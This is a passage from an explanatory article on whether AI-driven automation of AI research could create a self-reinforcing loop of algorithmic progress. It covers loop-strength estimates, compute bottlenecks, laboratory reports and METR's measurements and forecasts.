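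With this estimate, multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table below keeps research effort growing threefold a year and uses four of the algorithmic progress estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI makes research 4 times faster | Loop strength if AI makes it twice as fast |
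|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI for all the methods that go into a model. If both this estimate and the fourfold speed-up were right, the loop would already be strong enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work and because research depends on experiments as well as coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job gets only 1.6 times faster.

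The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. If the speed-up had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, that would be 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note published by METR (2026), two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

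A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal, because real companies keep adding researchers and computers. In a model of this kind, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually raises the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to about 2.3 times what these inputs would produce without feedback. If the inputs alone would triple efficiency every year, efficiency would end up growing about twelvefold a year. This acceleration would stop if the inputs stopped growing.

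### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI speeds up only one part of training a model. Suppose two parts each account for half the computation, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training is only about twice as efficient, and further improvements to that part would save almost no computation. They expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where it can check its results easily.

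Computing power could be another bottleneck. If every new idea needs a month of experiments on thousands of chips, adding a million AI researchers won't make those experiments finish sooner. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far AI companies can replace experiments with more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Better algorithms may also bring most of their benefit only when companies use them to train larger models. In an extreme case, once algorithms have improved beyond what the available computing power can exploit, further improvements add nothing.

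Revenue can ease these limits, because a more capable model earns more money to buy chips for experiments and training. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because it requires building chips and data centres. It can also meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

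Acceleration could also be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI could then keep getting better at improving algorithms with little effect on the rest of the economy.

### What the laboratories report

Most figures on research automation come from the companies that build the models, and few measure what the growth equations require. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change behind these numbers. Staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, agents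 could write and edit whole files.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. Code that takes almost no effort to write may be longer or less useful than code that takes an engineer all day, and coding is only part of a researcher's work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that a growing share of AI work doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each round of improvements helps with the next.

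Another Anthropic measurement comes closer to research ability by comparing the company's models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that AI is starting to help choose what to do as well as carry it out, but it doesn't show how much faster the next model arrived.

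In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison, a programmer, guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending this much implies that OpenAI thinks the agents are at least somewhat useful, but spending is an input to research. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, faster growth in research inputs lowers the estimated return to research unless algorithms also improve faster.

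Estimates from outside the companies are more modest. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People can badly misjudge their own productivity, however. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers, though that result is too old to be strong evidence about current agents.

METR has also tested agents on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. AI agents had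 made only small contributions to the contest so far.

This test started from code that people had already optimised heavily, so the agents had few easy improvements left to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. When developers first use such an agent, it may produce a burst of improvements, after which progress depends on people again until a better agent can make harder improvements. A measurement taken during the burst would overestimate the strength of the loop, and one taken just afterwards might underestimate what the next model could do.

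Forecasts differ accordingly. In a METR study of August 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median 8% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Experts gave 20%. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. A system could do this without passing the threshold if each successor were only slightly better at building the next one.

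The companies could narrow the uncertainty with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation each new model took to train and how their research budgets divide between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They would also like companies to give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or computing power and compare the results, but they admit this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.
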